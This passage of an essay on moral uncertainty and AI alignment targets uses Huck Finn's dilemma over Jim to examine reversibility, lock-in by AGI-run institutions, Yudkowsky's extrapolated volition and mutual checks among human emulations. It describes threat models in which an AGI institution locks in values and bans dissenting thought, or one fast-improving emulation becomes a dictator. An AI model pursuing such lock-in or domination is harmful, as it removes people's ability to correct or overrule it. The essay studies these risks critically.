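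Enhancement might weaken this defence. Alexander suggests that very clever people may never learn to distrust arguments, because no argument has ever been clever enough to deceive them. This might explain why a surprising number of terrorists have been engineers. An enhanced person would seldom lose an argument to anyone else, but could think of arguments good enough to deceive themselves.

### Keeping decisions reversible

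Someone who can't tell whether their hesitation is right can at least avoid actions they couldn't undo. Huck can hide Jim today and still turn him in tomorrow, but if he turns Jim in, he may never get him back. Huck could choose to hide Jim for this reason without first deciding whether slavery is wrong.

The observer from 1800 could use the same idea to delay progress. He might propose banning interracial marriage for 30 years while the country thinks it over, and call the ban reversible because Congress could lift it. But a couple who wait 30 years can't get those years back, so a delay that a country can reverse can still be irreversible for the people it affects.

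Future technology could make some decisions much harder to reverse. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular person. It argues that an institution run by AGI could pursue a chosen set of values for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. The institution could store whole minds, including emulations, in many places and correct any copying errors. For hard decisions, it could start a fresh copy of a mind whose values had never had the chance to drift. It could also ban any thinking that might change its values.

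The same technology could preserve a good doubt. If the original Huck remained in storage, an AI could show him what his enhanced self had become, and he might object to changes that the enhanced Huck no longer noticed. But if people in 1800 had stored the observer and given him permanent authority, his disgust would still determine the law. Letting stored people give evidence but not make decisions would be safer.

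Leaving everything open to change is also risky. If society had a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of becoming fixed in some permanent state, the chance would reach about 63% after 1,000 years and 99% after 5,000. Society may therefore need some permanent protection against anyone who tries to prevent further change. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests institutions that can change only through a few approved means, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. Anyone who gained control of the votes, or of what people were allowed to reflect on, could still get around this protection. A ruler could also make society more rigid gradually, so that people never faced an obvious moment to resist.

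Yudkowsky guessed that people would eventually want a permanent bill of rights to rule out the worst futures, but he refused to write it into the AI at the start. He said that if he listed ten rights, he would get at least three wrong.

### Starting from all of humanity

Jim would object to being sent back no matter what happened to Huck's conscience. So another way to protect him is to let people take part in decisions that affect them.

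Yudkowsky wanted to extrapolate all of humanity together instead of giving each person an AI that served only them, mainly because people could move from a collective arrangement to an individual one but couldn't go back. If the AI began with separate individuals, the programmers would have to decide permanently who counts as an individual and how individuals may affect one another. A collective volition could revise those decisions, for example by giving chimpanzees a vote. He also thought that programmers had no right to more influence than anyone else, and that including everyone would give people less reason to fight over the AI.

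He also hoped that hatred would tend to cancel out. Catholics and Protestants in Belfast hated each other, so their wishes conflicted, but Gandhi and Martin Luther King both loved everyone, so their wishes reinforced each other. Steve would oppose Fred's wish to see him dead, and few other people would share it.

Counting everyone's wishes works against private grudges and between groups that hate each other equally, but hatred doesn't cancel out if most people hate the same small group. In 1800, Jim's objection to slavery would have been one of many, but it might still have lost to a majority who wanted to own people or didn't care. Extrapolation would have to change many of their minds before counting their wishes could protect him.

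Yudkowsky raised this objection himself, imagining that only 20% of people would care about kindness after extrapolation. The other 80% wouldn't choose a hell for themselves, but they might let anyone with a powerful enough computer create and torture conscious beings. They might also exclude the kind 20% from future decisions or make them selfish too. He called this "a real possibility". He wouldn't change a running AI to prevent it, because he thought that would amount to taking over the world. Instead, the programmers could switch the AI off or let a Last Judge do so, and perhaps start again with a kinder group.

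A questioner told Yudkowsky that some rights shouldn't depend on a vote. Yudkowsky answered that an AI could learn about such rights only from the people who believe in them, and asked whether the questioner would want a small minority's idea of a right to have power over everyone else. The questioner replied that people should have that power only over themselves. Yudkowsky admitted that if this libertarian view was correct, he was wrong to allow any coercion. But he was no longer sure it was correct, so he preferred the arrangement that people could still change.

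His proposal also gives strong, settled wishes more weight than a simple majority vote would, so 10% of people who care deeply might outweigh 60% with a slight and muddled preference. Arbital's example is animal rights. Most people wouldn't gain much from hurting animals in a world with superintelligent AI, so even a small group that strongly objected should be able to prevent it. A small group of abolitionists might protect Jim in the same way.

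But people can hate as strongly as they care. A rule that counts intensity gives fanatics an advantage over people with mild, decent preferences. Bargaining can make this worse, as in the parliament where one cruel member in a hundred could demand everything in return for not creating hell. According to *The case for more Alignment Target Analysis (ATA)*, that flaw went unnoticed for many years. This is a reason to examine such rules closely before anyone builds an AI that follows them.

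### Emulations that restrain one another

Wyeth's uploading proposal relies on people to check one another without combining their wishes. Each emulation would pursue the values of the person it copies, and if a few turned out to be evil, the others would band together and enforce norms against them.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, was afraid of what people might do with the resources of whole stars or galaxies. Some might do terrible things on purpose, and others might waste most of their resources through mistakes about what was worth doing. Even rare failures would matter at that scale. If 100 billion people each controlled a star and only one in 10,000 used it to cause suffering, ten million stars would be used that way.

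Wyeth agreed that this was frightening but thought good government could prevent it. He acknowledged that humanity's record was poor, since we have laws against animal cruelty but also factory farms. Surveillance might be easier among emulations, but the possible suffering would be much greater. He was less worried about waste, and would accept losing perhaps 10–20% of what the future could contain if that meant humanity survived.

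Dai also asked why the first people to be emulated would share their power by emulating everyone else. Wyeth couldn't guarantee that he would be included. He said that if he were among the first, he would probably try to fill the second group with many members of the rationalist community, an online movement interested in clear reasoning, instead of taking sole power. He had suggested choosing the first few groups for their skill in philosophy. Dai pointed out that philosophers are unusually likely to be atheists, so religious people might object that these groups didn't represent them. Dai thought emulating carefully selected people might be acceptable, but feared that power would corrupt them.

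*3. Uploading*, part of a series of posts on AI and ethics, is more pessimistic. It argues that humans aren't aligned with one another, which is why they need locks and police, and that emulating them wouldn't change this. Whoever improved themselves fastest could become a dictator over everyone else, including the other emulations. In a virtual world, a dictator could also use torture and mind control more effectively than any in history.

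This check could fail quickly. Suppose there are 11 equally capable emulations, and one of them is evil. At first the other ten can easily restrain it. But if the evil one doubles its abilities every month and the others double theirs every two months, it will be more than ten times as capable as each of them after about seven months. If abilities simply add up, it will then be stronger than all ten together. The scruples that make the others trustworthy might also slow them down, for example if they refuse to make risky changes to their own minds.

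*3. Uploading* proposes that all copies of one person share a single vote, so that nobody could win an election by copying themselves. It also calls for a legal system run by a well-aligned AI at least twice as intelligent as the cleverest emulation. But if people knew how to build such an AI, they would have much less need to rely on emulations for safety.

Even if the emulations remained equally powerful, they would enforce whatever norms most of them held. If they all came from the respectable white families of Huck's town, they would band together against Huck for hiding Jim, a runaway slave. The group would protect Jim only if it included him and other enslaved people and gave them enough power to resist their owners.
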